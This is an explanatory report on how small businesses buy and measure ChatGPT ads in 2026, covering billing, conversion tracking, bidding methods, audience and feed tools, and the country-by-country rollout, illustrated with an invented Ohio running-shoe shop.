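OpenAI reviews an ad's title, text, picture and landing page before the ad can run. Automated systems, including language models, do most of this work and pass some cases to people. A review typically takes a few minutes, according to OpenAI's *Overview* for developers. The check on a new business is separate and can take longer.

If OpenAI rejects the ad, Maria sees the status "Not serving" and can hover over it to read the reason. She can edit the ad and submit it again, or ask for another review if she thinks OpenAI made a mistake. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Common Issues* lists common causes, such as wording that breaks the policies and landing pages that OpenAI can't open.

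Approval doesn't guarantee views. The campaign, the ad group and the ad must all be switched on, and the ad still has to win auctions. OpenAI asks advertisers to wait at least 24 hours before reporting a new campaign that has no views, unless they see a clear error. If Maria's ad still has no views after that, the likely causes are a low bid, an unfinished billing form, or hints so narrow that few conversations fit them.

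### The first report

Suppose Maria's first week brings 4,000 views and 40 clicks for $150. Ads Manager shows a click rate of 1%, an average CPC of $3.75 and an average CPM of $37.50. She can view the figures in a table or chart, or download them as a spreadsheet.

Views and clicks update about every 15 minutes, but the spending figure can lag by seven or eight hours. On the first morning, she may therefore see six clicks and a cost of $0, even though the clicks weren't free.

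OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* says there are no benchmarks yet for good performance, so Maria has to judge the result by her own profit. If one visitor in ten buys, 40 clicks bring four sales and $160, just above the $150 she spent. If one in twenty buys, they bring in $80, and she loses $70.

One week is too short to tell these cases apart. Even if one visitor in ten buys in the long run, there is about an 8% chance that 40 visitors produce one sale or none. On a budget of $25 a day, Maria needs several weeks before she can tell whether weak sales are due to the campaign or to chance.

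Ads Manager counts sales only if she has set up conversion tracking. Without it, she can add a tag to the ad's link and look for visits through that link in her website's statistics. She may find some from before the ad went live. OpenAI says that its review crawlers can follow tagged links, and that analytics software may mistake them for paid visitors. OpenAI doesn't charge for the crawlers' visits.

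### The bill

OpenAI charges Maria's card after showing her ads, once her unpaid spending reaches her account's payment threshold. OpenAI's *Billing & Payment* uses $25 as an example. At that threshold, her first bill would come on the first or second day of her campaign.

The threshold can rise as Maria pays. In OpenAI's example, it goes to $50 after two payments of $25, and to $100 after two payments of $50. Her $150 week would then appear on her card as four charges of $25, $25, $50 and $50, plus any tax. Each charge covers different ads, though the matching amounts look like duplicates. At the end of the month, OpenAI also charges any unpaid balance, even if it is below the threshold.

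The threshold only determines when Maria pays and doesn't limit what she spends. Large customers who pay by invoice can set a daily limit for their whole account, but OpenAI doesn't offer this to businesses that pay by card, which are the least able to absorb a surprise bill. If Maria runs three campaigns, she has to add up the three budgets herself.

Ads can keep appearing for up to 24 hours after she pauses a campaign, and she has to pay for them, within her budget. If she loses access to her account, her campaigns may keep running, and she would have to ask another administrator or OpenAI's support staff to pause them. If her card fails, OpenAI may stop the ads until she has paid.

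OpenAI generally doesn't give refunds just because an ad brought in fewer sales than the advertiser hoped or because someone overlooked a clear notice that a campaign was about to start. The missing start date in a first campaign may therefore lead to charges that the advertiser can't recover. OpenAI does look into technical faults, billing errors and spending that the advertiser never authorized.

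In October, OpenAI's sign-up page, *Advertise in ChatGPT*, offered new advertisers who spent $500 a $500 credit toward later ads. At $25 a day, Maria would need 20 days to qualify, so she should check the offer's deadline before counting on the credit.

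## June to November 2026: bidding for sales, choosing audiences and connecting online shops

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out campaigns that aim ads at people likely to buy, sign up or take another action the advertiser chooses. Until then, businesses using Ads Manager could pay only for views or clicks. The table shows when this and the other main additions appeared. Most of the dates come from PPC Land (2026).

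| Date in 2026 | Addition |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Pixel and Conversions API, for reporting sales to OpenAI |
| May | Product feeds; custom audiences for some advertisers; US targeting by state, media market and ZIP code |
| 5 June | Campaigns that seek conversions, billed per click |
| August | Automated bidding as the default; platform targeting; a report of sales after ad views |
| Week of 31 August | Ads Manager plugin; small customer lists for exclusion |
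| 16 September | Shopify and HubSpot connections; test of Sponsored Agents |
| After 4 September | Campaigns that seek conversions, billed per view |

### How a shop reports a sale

To look for buyers, OpenAI needs to know which earlier clicks led to sales. The pixel, a piece of code on the shop's website, reports sales from the customer's browser. The Conversions API sends similar reports from the shop's server.

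Suppose someone clicks Maria's ad. OpenAI adds a reference code to the end of the link, and the pixel stores that code in a cookie in the person's browser for 30 days. If the person buys a $120 pair of shoes, the pixel sends OpenAI the code, the time and the website's address, plus the price and product if Maria has set that up. OpenAI uses the code to find the click and, if the sale came soon enough after it, adds a conversion to Maria's report.

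The code doesn't help if the customer clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop, but OpenAI can then try to match the customer's contact details. According to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*, a reference page for developers, the shop can send the customer's email address, phone number and name as hashes, which are strings of 64 characters calculated from the original text. The same email address always produces the same hash, so a company that already has the address can identify the customer without receiving it in readable form. The shop can also send the customer's city and postal code unhashed and, through the Conversions API, their IP address.

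On 17 August, after ten days' notice, OpenAI made automatic matching the default for existing pixels. The pixel looks for customer details in forms on the website, hashes them and sends them with the sale data. This saves Maria some programming, but she still has to tell customers what she collects and get their consent where the law requires it. The pixel treats a visitor as having consented unless the website signals otherwise or the pixel finds an earlier refusal, so a shop in a country with strict consent rules should check the consent setting before it advertises. OpenAI says it does not currently use data from the pixel or the Conversions API to personalize ChatGPT for individual users.

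The Conversions API takes more technical work because the shop's server has to collect the reference code and send it with each sale, but the reports don't depend on the customer's browser, which may block or delete cookies. OpenAI's *Conversions API* also lists phone calls and physical stores as possible sources of a conversion. If a customer clicked Maria's ad and then bought something at her Columbus store, she could in principle report the sale, but her till would need to record something OpenAI can match, such as an email address, and she would have to send the report within seven days. If she uses both methods for online sales, she should give each sale the same ID in both reports so that OpenAI counts it once.

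Maria sees only total conversions, as with views and clicks, and can use them to work out her cost per conversion. When OpenAI cannot trace a sale to a click, it may estimate the connection from patterns in other sales. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* warns that reported totals can include these estimates.

Since 19 August, OpenAI has also reported "view-through" conversions in a separate column. These are sales within a day of someone seeing an ad without clicking it. They are weaker evidence that the ad worked, because a runner who saw the ad may already have chosen Maria's shop. Sales after clicks have the same problem to a lesser degree.

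OpenAI both sells the ads and counts the sales, so Maria should compare its figures with her own order records. She can also connect Google Analytics 4, Google's website-statistics service, to see how the two companies credit sales to ads. Their totals can differ without either being wrong, since the companies may use different time limits for crediting a sale or treat missing cookies differently.

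### Bidding $40 for a sale

In a campaign that seeks conversions, Maria chooses one event, such as a purchase, and can set a bid cap. The cap is the most she is willing to bid for that event. OpenAI's system predicts how likely a conversion is and uses the prediction to set a bid in the auction. OpenAI has not published the exact formula, but the simplest version is:

bid per click = bid cap × predicted chance of a sale after a click

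Maria makes $40 on a pair of shoes, so she sets a cap of $40 per sale. If the system predicts a 5% chance that a click will lead to a sale, it bids about $40 × 0.05 = $2 for the click. It would bid $4 for someone with a 10% chance and 40 cents for someone with a 1% chance. A fixed bid of $3 would be too low for the likely buyer and far too high for the unlikely one. Advertisers call this method oCPC, or optimized cost per click, because Maria still pays for clicks, but the system bids more for those likely to lead to sales.

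The cap does not guarantee a cost of $40 per sale. If Maria pays $2 a click and 5% of visitors buy, she needs 20 clicks per sale on average, which cost $40. If only 2.5% buy, she needs 40 clicks and pays $80, twice her profit on the shoes. A sale can also cost less than $40. At an auction price of $1.50 a click and a 5% sales rate, it costs $30. Even if the 5% prediction is accurate, there is about a 36% probability that 20 clicks bring no sale.

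Small shops also give the system few sales to learn from. At $2 a click, Maria's $175 a week buys 87 clicks and about four sales. OpenAI advises advertisers to choose an event that happens often enough to judge. Maria could choose the start of a checkout if her account offers it, but the system would then look for people who start checkouts, some of whom never pay. She can't change a campaign's event after creating it, so she would have to set up a new campaign. Her campaign may also spend less than its budget, because OpenAI says its goal in these campaigns is to improve conversion outcomes, "not simply use the full budget".

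OpenAI said that by 31 August, most campaigns used either pay-per-click or "outcome-optimized" bidding. It counted the two together, so this doesn't show how many advertisers had moved from ordinary pay-per-click to outcome-optimized bidding.

### Paying for views while seeking sales

With oCPM, or optimized cost per thousand views, Maria pays for views while the system optimizes for sales. If 1% of people who see her ad click it and 5% of those buy, she gets one sale per 2,000 views. A cap of $40 per sale therefore implies a bid of two cents a view, or $20 per thousand views.

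The system also counts sales to people who saw the ad but didn't click. If it counted one of these for every sale after a click, the predicted value of a view would double, and the same $40 cap would imply a CPM of $40. The higher price makes sense if the ad caused the extra sales, but if those customers would have bought anyway, Maria would be paying more without gaining sales.

OpenAI prefers billing by view. *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, its help page on both types of billing, says that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". Part of the difference may come from how sales are counted, since billing by view lets the system pursue sales that billing by click leaves out. For Maria's shop, with a budget of $25 a day, billing by click looks like the safer start, because she pays nothing for views that don't lead to a click.

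Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager Plugin, Audience Updates, Product Feeds & More* (2026) reproduced an email in which OpenAI described the option as "coming soon" in early September. OpenAI's developer pages still describe the system as seeking only sales that follow a click, but they probably reflect the earlier design, since the help page now explains how to set up billing by view.

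Maria's cap doesn't apply if she leaves the bidding on the default, "Maximize results". OpenAI doesn't guarantee a cost per sale or a return on ad spend under this setting, so if $175 brings only two sales, each costs her $87.50. The setting suits a business that cares more about the number of sales than the cost of each, such as a new subscription service looking for its first customers.

### Reports of ads that cost nothing until a sale

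In May, OpenAI promised cost-per-action (CPA) pricing, under which advertisers pay only for results. Maria, for example, would owe nothing for 100 clicks that brought no sales. About a month after the promise, The Keyword reported that OpenAI was testing CPA pricing with selected advertisers, who needed a working pixel or Conversions API to take part. Some coverage has suggested that advertisers can pay this way, but OpenAI had not confirmed the test.

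According to OpenAI's help page, advertisers in conversion campaigns pay for clicks or views, not for conversions. If some advertisers do pay per conversion, they may be in a separate private pilot, which a help page for ordinary advertisers need not cover.

The reports may also have described the new conversion campaigns under another name. Those campaigns began rolling out at about the same time and also require conversion tracking. OpenAI's *Ad Groups*, a page for developers, calls the advertiser's maximum a "CPA bid" although OpenAI charges by the click. Anyone who saw that label in an early version could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI would charge per sale. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a small business that signs up today can expect to pay for some clicks or views that don't lead to sales.

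In Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation*, OpenAI describes a future AI agent that a restaurant owner could tell to spend $500 a month and no more than $5 per reservation. The example could add to the confusion, because Ads Manager can use a cap when it bids for reservations but doesn't guarantee them at that price.

### Choosing places and platforms

According to The Keyword, the local targeting OpenAI added in late May covers states, ZIP codes and "designated market areas", the regions American television stations use to sell ads. This made ChatGPT ads usable for businesses that serve one area, such as a plumber in Columbus who gains nothing from a click in Seattle. Maria can keep her national campaign for the online shop and run another in a few ZIP codes for the store, though each campaign needs its own budget.

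In August, OpenAI documented a setting that lets advertisers choose among three ChatGPT platforms. Reports still divided results into only two groups, according to PPC Land, so advertisers couldn't see separate results for all three. The setting is most useful to businesses whose products work on only one kind of device, such as app makers. Maria has little reason to divide her audience further, since her shoes don't depend on the customer's phone and she gets only five to eight clicks a day.

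### Customer lists and the 25,000 minimum

A custom audience is a list of customers or prospects that the advertiser uploads, usually as email addresses or phone numbers. The advertiser can show ads only to people on the list, exclude them, or bid more or less to reach them. For example, a bid multiplier of 5 would raise Maria's maximum bid from $3 to $15 whenever someone on the list might see her ad.

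Most small firms can use a customer list only to exclude people from seeing their ads. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched people to target a list or adjust bids, and its *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* recommends 100,000. A shop that gains 20 new customers a day would need almost three and a half years to collect 25,000. It would take longer if OpenAI couldn't match some of their addresses, because those don't count. If OpenAI matched half, the shop would need a list of 50,000.

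According to PPC Land, the minimum list size is a privacy measure, since a very short list would let an advertiser target a few identifiable people. But it also favors larger advertisers, because Maria can't bid extra for her 3,000 customers the way a national sportswear chain can for its best ones, even though hers may matter more to her business.

In July, PPC Land reported that OpenAI didn't let advertisers use lists below the minimum size at all. OpenAI relaxed the rule around the end of August, and advertisers can now use smaller lists to exclude people. Maria can therefore stop paying for clicks from customers who bought shoes last month. She should probably exclude only recent buyers, because runners wear out their shoes and come back. She can now also add or remove names without building a new list.

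OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, and Maria can hash the addresses before she uploads them. She still needs the right to use her customers' details this way. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalized ads are unavailable there.

### Turning a catalog into ads

A product feed is a file that lists a shop's products with their names, prices, pictures and links. Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* described how retailers have been able, since May, to give OpenAI this file and let its system make the ads. If Maria sells 300 kinds of shoe, she no longer has to write 300 ads or update each one when a price changes. She uploads the file, chooses which products to include (such as trail shoes under $150) and selects the image field for a single ad template.

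The feed needs regular updates because products expire after two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Create Campaigns from Product Feeds*. If Maria uploads a spreadsheet by hand and then goes on a three-week holiday, her products could drop out of the campaign. OpenAI recommends a file at a fixed web address or an automatic transfer, which is easy for a large retailer's technical staff but may be a nuisance for a shop without any. A feed also saves little work for a seller with only a few products, such as a potter who sells six kinds of bowl.

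New feed campaigns can target or exclude only whole countries, so a furniture shop that delivers only within Ohio could pay for clicks from people in California. Labeling products "Ohio" in the feed doesn't help, because labels sort the products and don't affect where the ads appear. Such a shop would do better with ordinary ads targeted by ZIP code.

A feed in Ads Manager doesn't put the products into ChatGPT's unpaid shopping answers, though OpenAI says it may offer that later. For now, the shop's ads can show ratings and sale prices, and sometimes a carousel, which is a scrollable row of products. Sensor Tower estimated that carousels made up about 23% of ChatGPT's desktop ads in the United States in the second half of August, according to PPC Land. OpenAI reports how often people see each product card but doesn't bill these as additional ad views.

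### The Shopify connection

Many small sellers already keep a product list with Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops. On 16 September, OpenAI named Shopify as its first e-commerce partner. Nichols (2026), in *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*, reported that merchants could sync their shops and advertise in ChatGPT in the United States.

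Shopify's app takes product information from the merchant's Shopify catalog, which should spare a small seller most of the work of preparing a feed. Merchants can also create and manage their ads through the app. On 23 September, it became available in the other countries where ChatGPT has ads, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026).

The shop connection is probably the most useful of the new tools for a one-person online shop, because it removes a technical job the owner would otherwise have to learn or pay for. The owner still has to choose a budget and find out whether the ads make money. The connection doesn't help a hairdresser or a builder with no catalog.

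HubSpot, whose software tracks customers and sales inquiries, joined on the same day. Its customers can use HubSpot to create ChatGPT ads, check results and follow up on inquiries from the ads. This suits a small accounting firm better than a shoe shop, because the firm's sales often begin with an inquiry and close weeks later.

### Managing ads by talking to ChatGPT

Around the start of September, OpenAI described to advertisers its Ads Manager plugin, which lets them run campaigns from ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An advertiser adds the plugin, connects an ad account and types instructions in ordinary language. Maria could ask for three ads based on her trail-shoe page, or why Tuesday's ads got no views. The plugin can also change live campaigns, but it shows her each change first and makes it only if she approves.

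For someone who does her own marketing after closing the shop, this can replace a lot of clicking through menus and reading help pages. It is less reliable for deciding how much to spend. OpenAI earns more when Maria's budget rises, so she should check any advice to raise it against her own profit.

Meta had opened its ad system to both Claude and ChatGPT in April. A small business that uses ChatGPT can therefore manage both its Facebook and ChatGPT ads from ChatGPT. PPC Land found nothing in OpenAI's announcement about access for other companies' assistants, so a business that uses Claude may still have to manage its ChatGPT ads directly in OpenAI's Ads Manager.

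### Sponsored Business Agents

With a Sponsored Business Agent, someone who clicks an ad for running shoes could ask the shop's automated agent whether a shoe suits wide feet, compare it with another and go to the shop's website. OpenAI labels the chat as advertising and says it is kept separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier conversations.

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) reported the first sighting of a campaign type called "Agent", which the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas noticed in some accounts on 31 July. OpenAI announced a test of it on 16 September. The Korean report says the test covers some American advertisers, and OpenAI's help pages still refer to early access, so a small business can't count on getting it.

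The agent could save a small seller from answering the same questions by email, or losing customers who don't want to wait until morning for a reply. But the business has to build and test the agent in Ads Manager before publishing it and adding it to a campaign. It also has to keep the agent's information correct. If Maria shortened her return period without updating the agent, it could keep giving customers the old one.

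## June to October 2026: opening the tool country by country

In mid-June 2026, only businesses in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could use Ads Manager, according to OpenAI's *Ads Manager Beta Overview*. By 21 October, OpenAI had extended ChatGPT ads to 89 countries, and it was opening Ads Manager in new countries on the same day that ads launched there.

A report that ChatGPT ads have "launched" in a country can mean that people there see ads, that businesses there can buy them through Ads Manager, or that advertisers abroad can target people there. These don't always happen at the same time. British users could see ads from 6 June, but British shops couldn't buy them in Ads Manager until 22 June. Even now, a shop with a new British account may be able to advertise in Britain but not in France.

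### When ads started and when businesses could buy them

| Country or region | Ads start (2026) | Ads Manager opens to local businesses (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 February | 5 May |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Between 26 March and 7 May | By mid-June |
| United Kingdom | 6 June | 22 June |
| Japan, South Korea | 22 June | Between 24 June and 2 July |
| Brazil, Mexico | By 17 August | 17 August |
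| 31 European countries | 24 August | 31 August |
| India | 27 August | 31 August |
| 11 countries in the Middle East and North Africa | About 2 September | Between 31 August and 2 September |
| Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | By 24 September | Between 2 and 24 September |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | 23 September | 23 September |
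| 26 more countries | 21 October | 21 October |

Many of these dates come from a timeline by PPC Land (2026), and most of the rest come from OpenAI's announcements and help pages. OpenAI hasn't published a full list of launch dates, so some entries are ranges. For example, OpenAI's *Ads Manager Availability* listed Japan and South Korea as "Coming Soon" on 24 June and as "Available" by 2 July.

The sources differ on the dates of two launches. In an update dated 11 August, OpenAI wrote that ads had already launched in Brazil and Mexico, but PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads, reaching 9 total* (2026) gives 17 August as the day all the ways of buying opened there. For India, PPC Land gives 29 August, but exchange4media's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (2026) reported the launch on the morning of 27 August. For India, 27 August is more likely, and it also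 fits an OpenAI executive's remark that the company had added India and the 31 European countries within five days.

The wait for self-serve buyers fell from 85 days in the United States to 16 in the United Kingdom, seven in the 31 European countries and four in India. The seven Asian markets and the last 26 countries had no wait. During the earlier waits, only businesses that went through OpenAI's sales staff or a partner could advertise, so ending the waits removed a head start that mostly helped larger companies.

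Adthena checked 169,560 British ChatGPT results in June and found no ads, according to PPC Land. That may be partly because British businesses had no self-serve access for most of the month. Adthena could also have missed ads if it ran its checks while logged out. In May, Digiday reported that advertisers could reach logged-out users in the United States but not everywhere.

OpenAI seems to have started with countries where ads were likely to earn the most. Claire Holubowsky of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday that the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil had relatively heavy online advertising and larger ChatGPT audiences. Japan and South Korea were also the first markets where most people don't write to ChatGPT in English, so OpenAI's system now had to match context hints to conversations in Japanese and Korean (PPC Land, *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea*, 2026).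 Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, found almost no public data on how the ads perform outside the United States and the United Kingdom, so it is hard to tell how well the matching works in other languages.

### The opening on 31 August

On 31 August, in the post reporting the $1 billion run rate, OpenAI said businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could start buying ads through Ads Manager "later today".

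In Europe, ads had been running for a week, and self-serve access now followed, as OpenAI had promised on 18 August.

In India, ads had been running for four days. More than 50 brands were due to start advertising in the first week, with WPP and Omnicom as the first agency partners. exchange4media reported at the time that Ads Manager would open to Indian businesses on 4 September. OpenAI evidently opened it sooner than planned, since it included India in the 31 August announcement and listed the country as available on its help page by 2 September.

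In the Middle East and North Africa, ads and Ads Manager arrived at about the same time. Thrad, which sells advertising in AI chatbots, said ChatGPT ads opened across the region on 2 September, according to ExchangeWire (2026). A day later, Owais (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads in the MENA Region*, noted that OpenAI had not published a launch date specific to the region. Time zones may explain part of the difference, because the evening of 31 August in California is already 1 September in Cairo.

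The regional opening was also less complete than it sounded. By 2 September, OpenAI's help page listed 11 countries in the region: Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Oman, Qatar and Tunisia. It didn't list the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Israel or Turkey. A shop owner in Dubai could easily have missed this, since tbreak, a news site based in the Emirates, reported that advertisers in the Middle East could now use Ads Manager but didn't mention that the Emirates wasn't on the list. CTech, an Israeli site, did report that ads were not yet available in Israel.

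OpenAI's announcement didn't explain these omissions, but all four countries were on the list by 24 September.

### Why the country counts differ

OpenAI's 31 August post said ads were available in "over 40 countries", while its help page two days later listed 52 countries with self-serve access. The first figure almost certainly covers only the countries where ads were already running before OpenAI added the Middle East and North Africa. PPC Land counted 41 of these, and the 11 new countries bring the total to 52.

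| Date (2026) | Countries | How the number adds up |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, before the opening | 41 | 9 earlier markets, 31 European countries and India |
| 2 September | 52 | 11 in the Middle East and North Africa |
| 24 September | 63 | 7 Asian markets, plus Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates |
| 21 October | 89 | 26 more countries |

The count of 63 comes from OpenAI's help page, which Rijo checked on 24 September. The day before, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* had given the number of countries with ads as "more than 60" and linked to that page. By then, the lists of countries with ads and with self-serve access seem to have become the same.

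On 21 October, OpenAI put the new total at 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63, but this looks like a mistake, since 63 plus 26 is 89.

Fourteen of the 26 new countries are in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru, according to The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026). The others include Nigeria, South Africa, Serbia, Ukraine, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Advertisers in the new markets could buy ads themselves or through a partner, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan and 25 more countries* (2026).

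### Where a buyer must be based

To use Ads Manager, a business must be in one of the listed countries, regardless of where its customers live. Between 2 and 24 September, OpenAI added a note to the help page saying that this requirement applies to "the legal entity that will advertise and be billed".

For example, a fashion label registered in Lagos couldn't buy through Ads Manager in early October, even if most of its customers were in London, because OpenAI hadn't yet added Nigeria. If its owners also had a British company, that company could have bought the ads. The rule therefore favors firms with subsidiaries in several countries. Rijo's example is a regional head office in Singapore, which can buy directly because Singapore is on the list.

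A business in an unlisted country can create an account but can't buy ads through it until OpenAI opens access there. OpenAI says it will notify the business when that happens. In the meantime, larger companies can ask OpenAI's sales team for help, but a small firm would probably have to find a partner willing to take it on. When India still lacked self-serve access, PPC Land found no public information on whether OpenAI's technology partners limited their services by country.

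A business in a listed country may still be unable to advertise. A dentist in Manchester, for example, generally can't, because OpenAI limits healthcare ads outside the United States.

### Where a buyer may show its ads

A buyer also has to choose the countries where its ads can appear. OpenAI warns that excluding other countries doesn't by itself keep a campaign in the United States, so a buyer who wants to advertise only there has to select it. If Maria, who owns the invented running-shoe shop in Ohio, only excluded Canada and Mexico, her ads might still appear in Britain or Japan, and she would pay for clicks from people she can't serve.

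Some new self-serve accounts can advertise only in their home country at first. OpenAI lifts this limit automatically once it has verified the advertiser's identity and the account has spent enough on ads at home. Only spending on ads that have run counts, so setting a large budget doesn't help. OpenAI's help page doesn't say how much an advertiser must spend or which new accounts face the limit, so a small exporter can't easily predict when it will be able to advertise abroad.

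The rule doesn't affect Maria, because all her customers are in the United States. It would be an obstacle for someone in Reykjavik who sells wool sweaters to Americans. Iceland has only about 400,000 people, and most of them don't need to buy Icelandic sweaters online. The seller might have to pay for ads that bring in few sales before reaching the people who would buy. OpenAI may want to limit the harm a fraudulent new account can do, but the rule does the most harm to honest exporters in small countries.

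If a restricted advertiser chooses only foreign countries, Ads Manager may block the campaign from being published. It may still let the advertiser save a draft, so saving a campaign doesn't mean the ads can run.

The local areas that advertisers can target vary by country. A bakery in Lyon should search for its city while setting up the campaign, before it adds a payment card. If OpenAI doesn't offer a suitable area, the bakery could pay for clicks from Paris.

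### The smallest budget in each currency

OpenAI sets a separate minimum daily budget for each billing currency. It listed 10 currencies on 21 August and 37 by late October. The table shows some of the October minimums, with the most OpenAI can charge in a day (twice the budget) and in a full week (seven times the budget).

| Currency | Minimum daily budget | Most in one day | Most in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
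| US dollar | $25 | $50 | $175 |
| Euro | €15 | €30 | €105 |
| British pound | £15 | £30 | £105 |
| Indian rupee | ₹725 | ₹1,450 | ₹5,075 |
| Brazilian real | R$40 | R$80 | R$280 |
| Japanese yen | ¥2,500 | ¥5,000 | ¥17,500 |
| UAE dirham | 65 AED | 130 AED | 455 AED |
| Saudi riyal | 50 SAR | 100 SAR | 350 SAR |
| Pakistani rupee | 2,100 PKR | 4,200 PKR | 14,700 PKR |

The minimums vary in dollar value rather than all being equivalent to $25. The dirham and the riyal are pegged to the dollar, so the minimum is just under $18 in the Emirates and about $13 in Saudi Arabia. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the Indian minimum is about $8 a day. Britain's £15 minimum is higher than the €15 minimum in the euro countries because a pound is worth more than a euro.

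OpenAI hasn't explained how it chose these amounts. It may have set lower minimums where clicks are cheaper or where small firms have less to spend. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. At that price, ₹725 would buy only two clicks a day, so an Indian shop spending the minimum would need much cheaper clicks to learn anything useful.

The list leaves out some local currencies, including the Egyptian pound and the Turkish lira, although businesses in both countries can use Ads Manager. They presumably have to pay in another currency, which makes their costs in local money harder to predict.

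PPC Land noticed that OpenAI had published the rupee minimum before ads launched in India. A new currency on the list may therefore be an early sign of where OpenAI plans to expand next.

### What European users see

OpenAI doesn't yet personalize ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the 27 European Union members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). These are the same 31 countries where ads began on 24 August. The limit doesn't cover the United Kingdom.

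Users in these countries see ads based on the current conversation, their rough location and their device, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI doesn't use their earlier chats or ChatGPT's memories of them to choose ads. If someone in Berlin plans a bicycle commute on Monday and asks for a soup recipe on Wednesday, they won't see a bicycle ad because of the earlier chat. In the United States, they could if they had left personalization on.

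OpenAI says it will ask European users to opt in before it personalizes their ads. Some European news reports treated the August launch itself as opt-in, an error Notebookcheck corrected at the time. Personalized ads weren't yet available, so users had nothing to agree to and could see ordinary ads without consenting to personalization.

European data-protection law probably explains this caution. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Meta couldn't rely on its own business interests to justify personalized ads without users' consent. Conversations with ChatGPT can be much more revealing than a list of liked pages, so OpenAI has good reason to settle the consent question first. PPC Land found no similar limit for India, where most of the new data-protection rules take effect around May 2027.

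Personalization was still unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland in late October, according to OpenAI's guide to creating campaigns. OpenAI has not given a date for changing this.

### What European law changes for buyers

Without personalization, the current conversation matters more. A Berlin bicycle shop has to reach the commuter during Monday's chat, so it needs context hints that describe that situation well. The limit depends on where the users are, so an American shop advertising in Germany faces it too.

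The limit may hurt large advertisers more than small ones, because it also rules out targeting by customer list, and few small shops have enough customers to do that. Small shops lose the option of excluding recent customers, though.

Measuring sales is also harder in Europe, because EU rules generally require a visitor's consent before the pixel can store its cookie. Digiday reported around the end of April that OpenAI had added code to the pixel for managing consent, which suggested that it was preparing for Europe. If a shop makes ten sales from its ads and four of the buyers refuse the cookie, the pixel may directly link only six of the sales to the ads. The ads would then look less profitable than they are, and there would be less sales data for optimizing a campaign aimed at conversions. OpenAI's estimates may account for some of the missing sales.

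Another European law will soon place more duties on OpenAI itself. On 31 August, the same day Ads Manager opened to European businesses, the European Commission named ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

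OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the EU risk rules, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

The law also requires very large search engines that show ads to keep a public archive of them. For each ad, the archive must show its content, the advertiser, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it last ran. OpenAI is responsible for the archive, so a small advertiser wouldn't have to file anything. Small advertisers and their competitors could look up each other's ads, which would be useful for a shop that can't afford market research.

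It isn't yet clear how many ChatGPT ads the archive will have to include. The Commission's decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the questions the decision raises. One is presumably whether the archive must include ads that appear below answers ChatGPT wrote without searching the web.

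## Small businesses among the advertisers since 31 August 2026

In its post of 31 August, OpenAI wrote that small and medium-sized businesses "now represent a material share" of its ad business. It gave no percentage and doesn't appear to have published one since.

### What "a material share" could mean

In accounting, an amount is "material" if it is large enough to affect an investor's judgment. There is no fixed threshold, though auditors often start from 5%. OpenAI's wording could therefore describe a share of 5% or 40%. OpenAI may also have used the word loosely, since it was writing a blog post rather than an audited report.

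"The business" is vague too. It probably means revenue, because small firms are likely to be most of the advertisers, and "a material share" would be an odd way to describe a majority. But OpenAI wrote in the same post that advertisers outside the United States "represent a growing share of revenue", so it could have written "revenue" for small firms as well.

AI News reported the claim as a material share of "total ad revenue", which is a reasonable reading but firmer than the original. OpenAI's post doesn't break down American revenue by advertiser size, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that small firms provide a substantial share of ad revenue in the United States. That version may come from merging the sentence about small firms with the one about advertisers outside the United States.

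The stronger claim could still be true. American businesses had been able to use Ads Manager for almost four months by then, longer than businesses anywhere else, so they probably accounted for much of the small-firm revenue. European and Indian businesses could hardly have contributed through Ads Manager, because it opened to them only that day.

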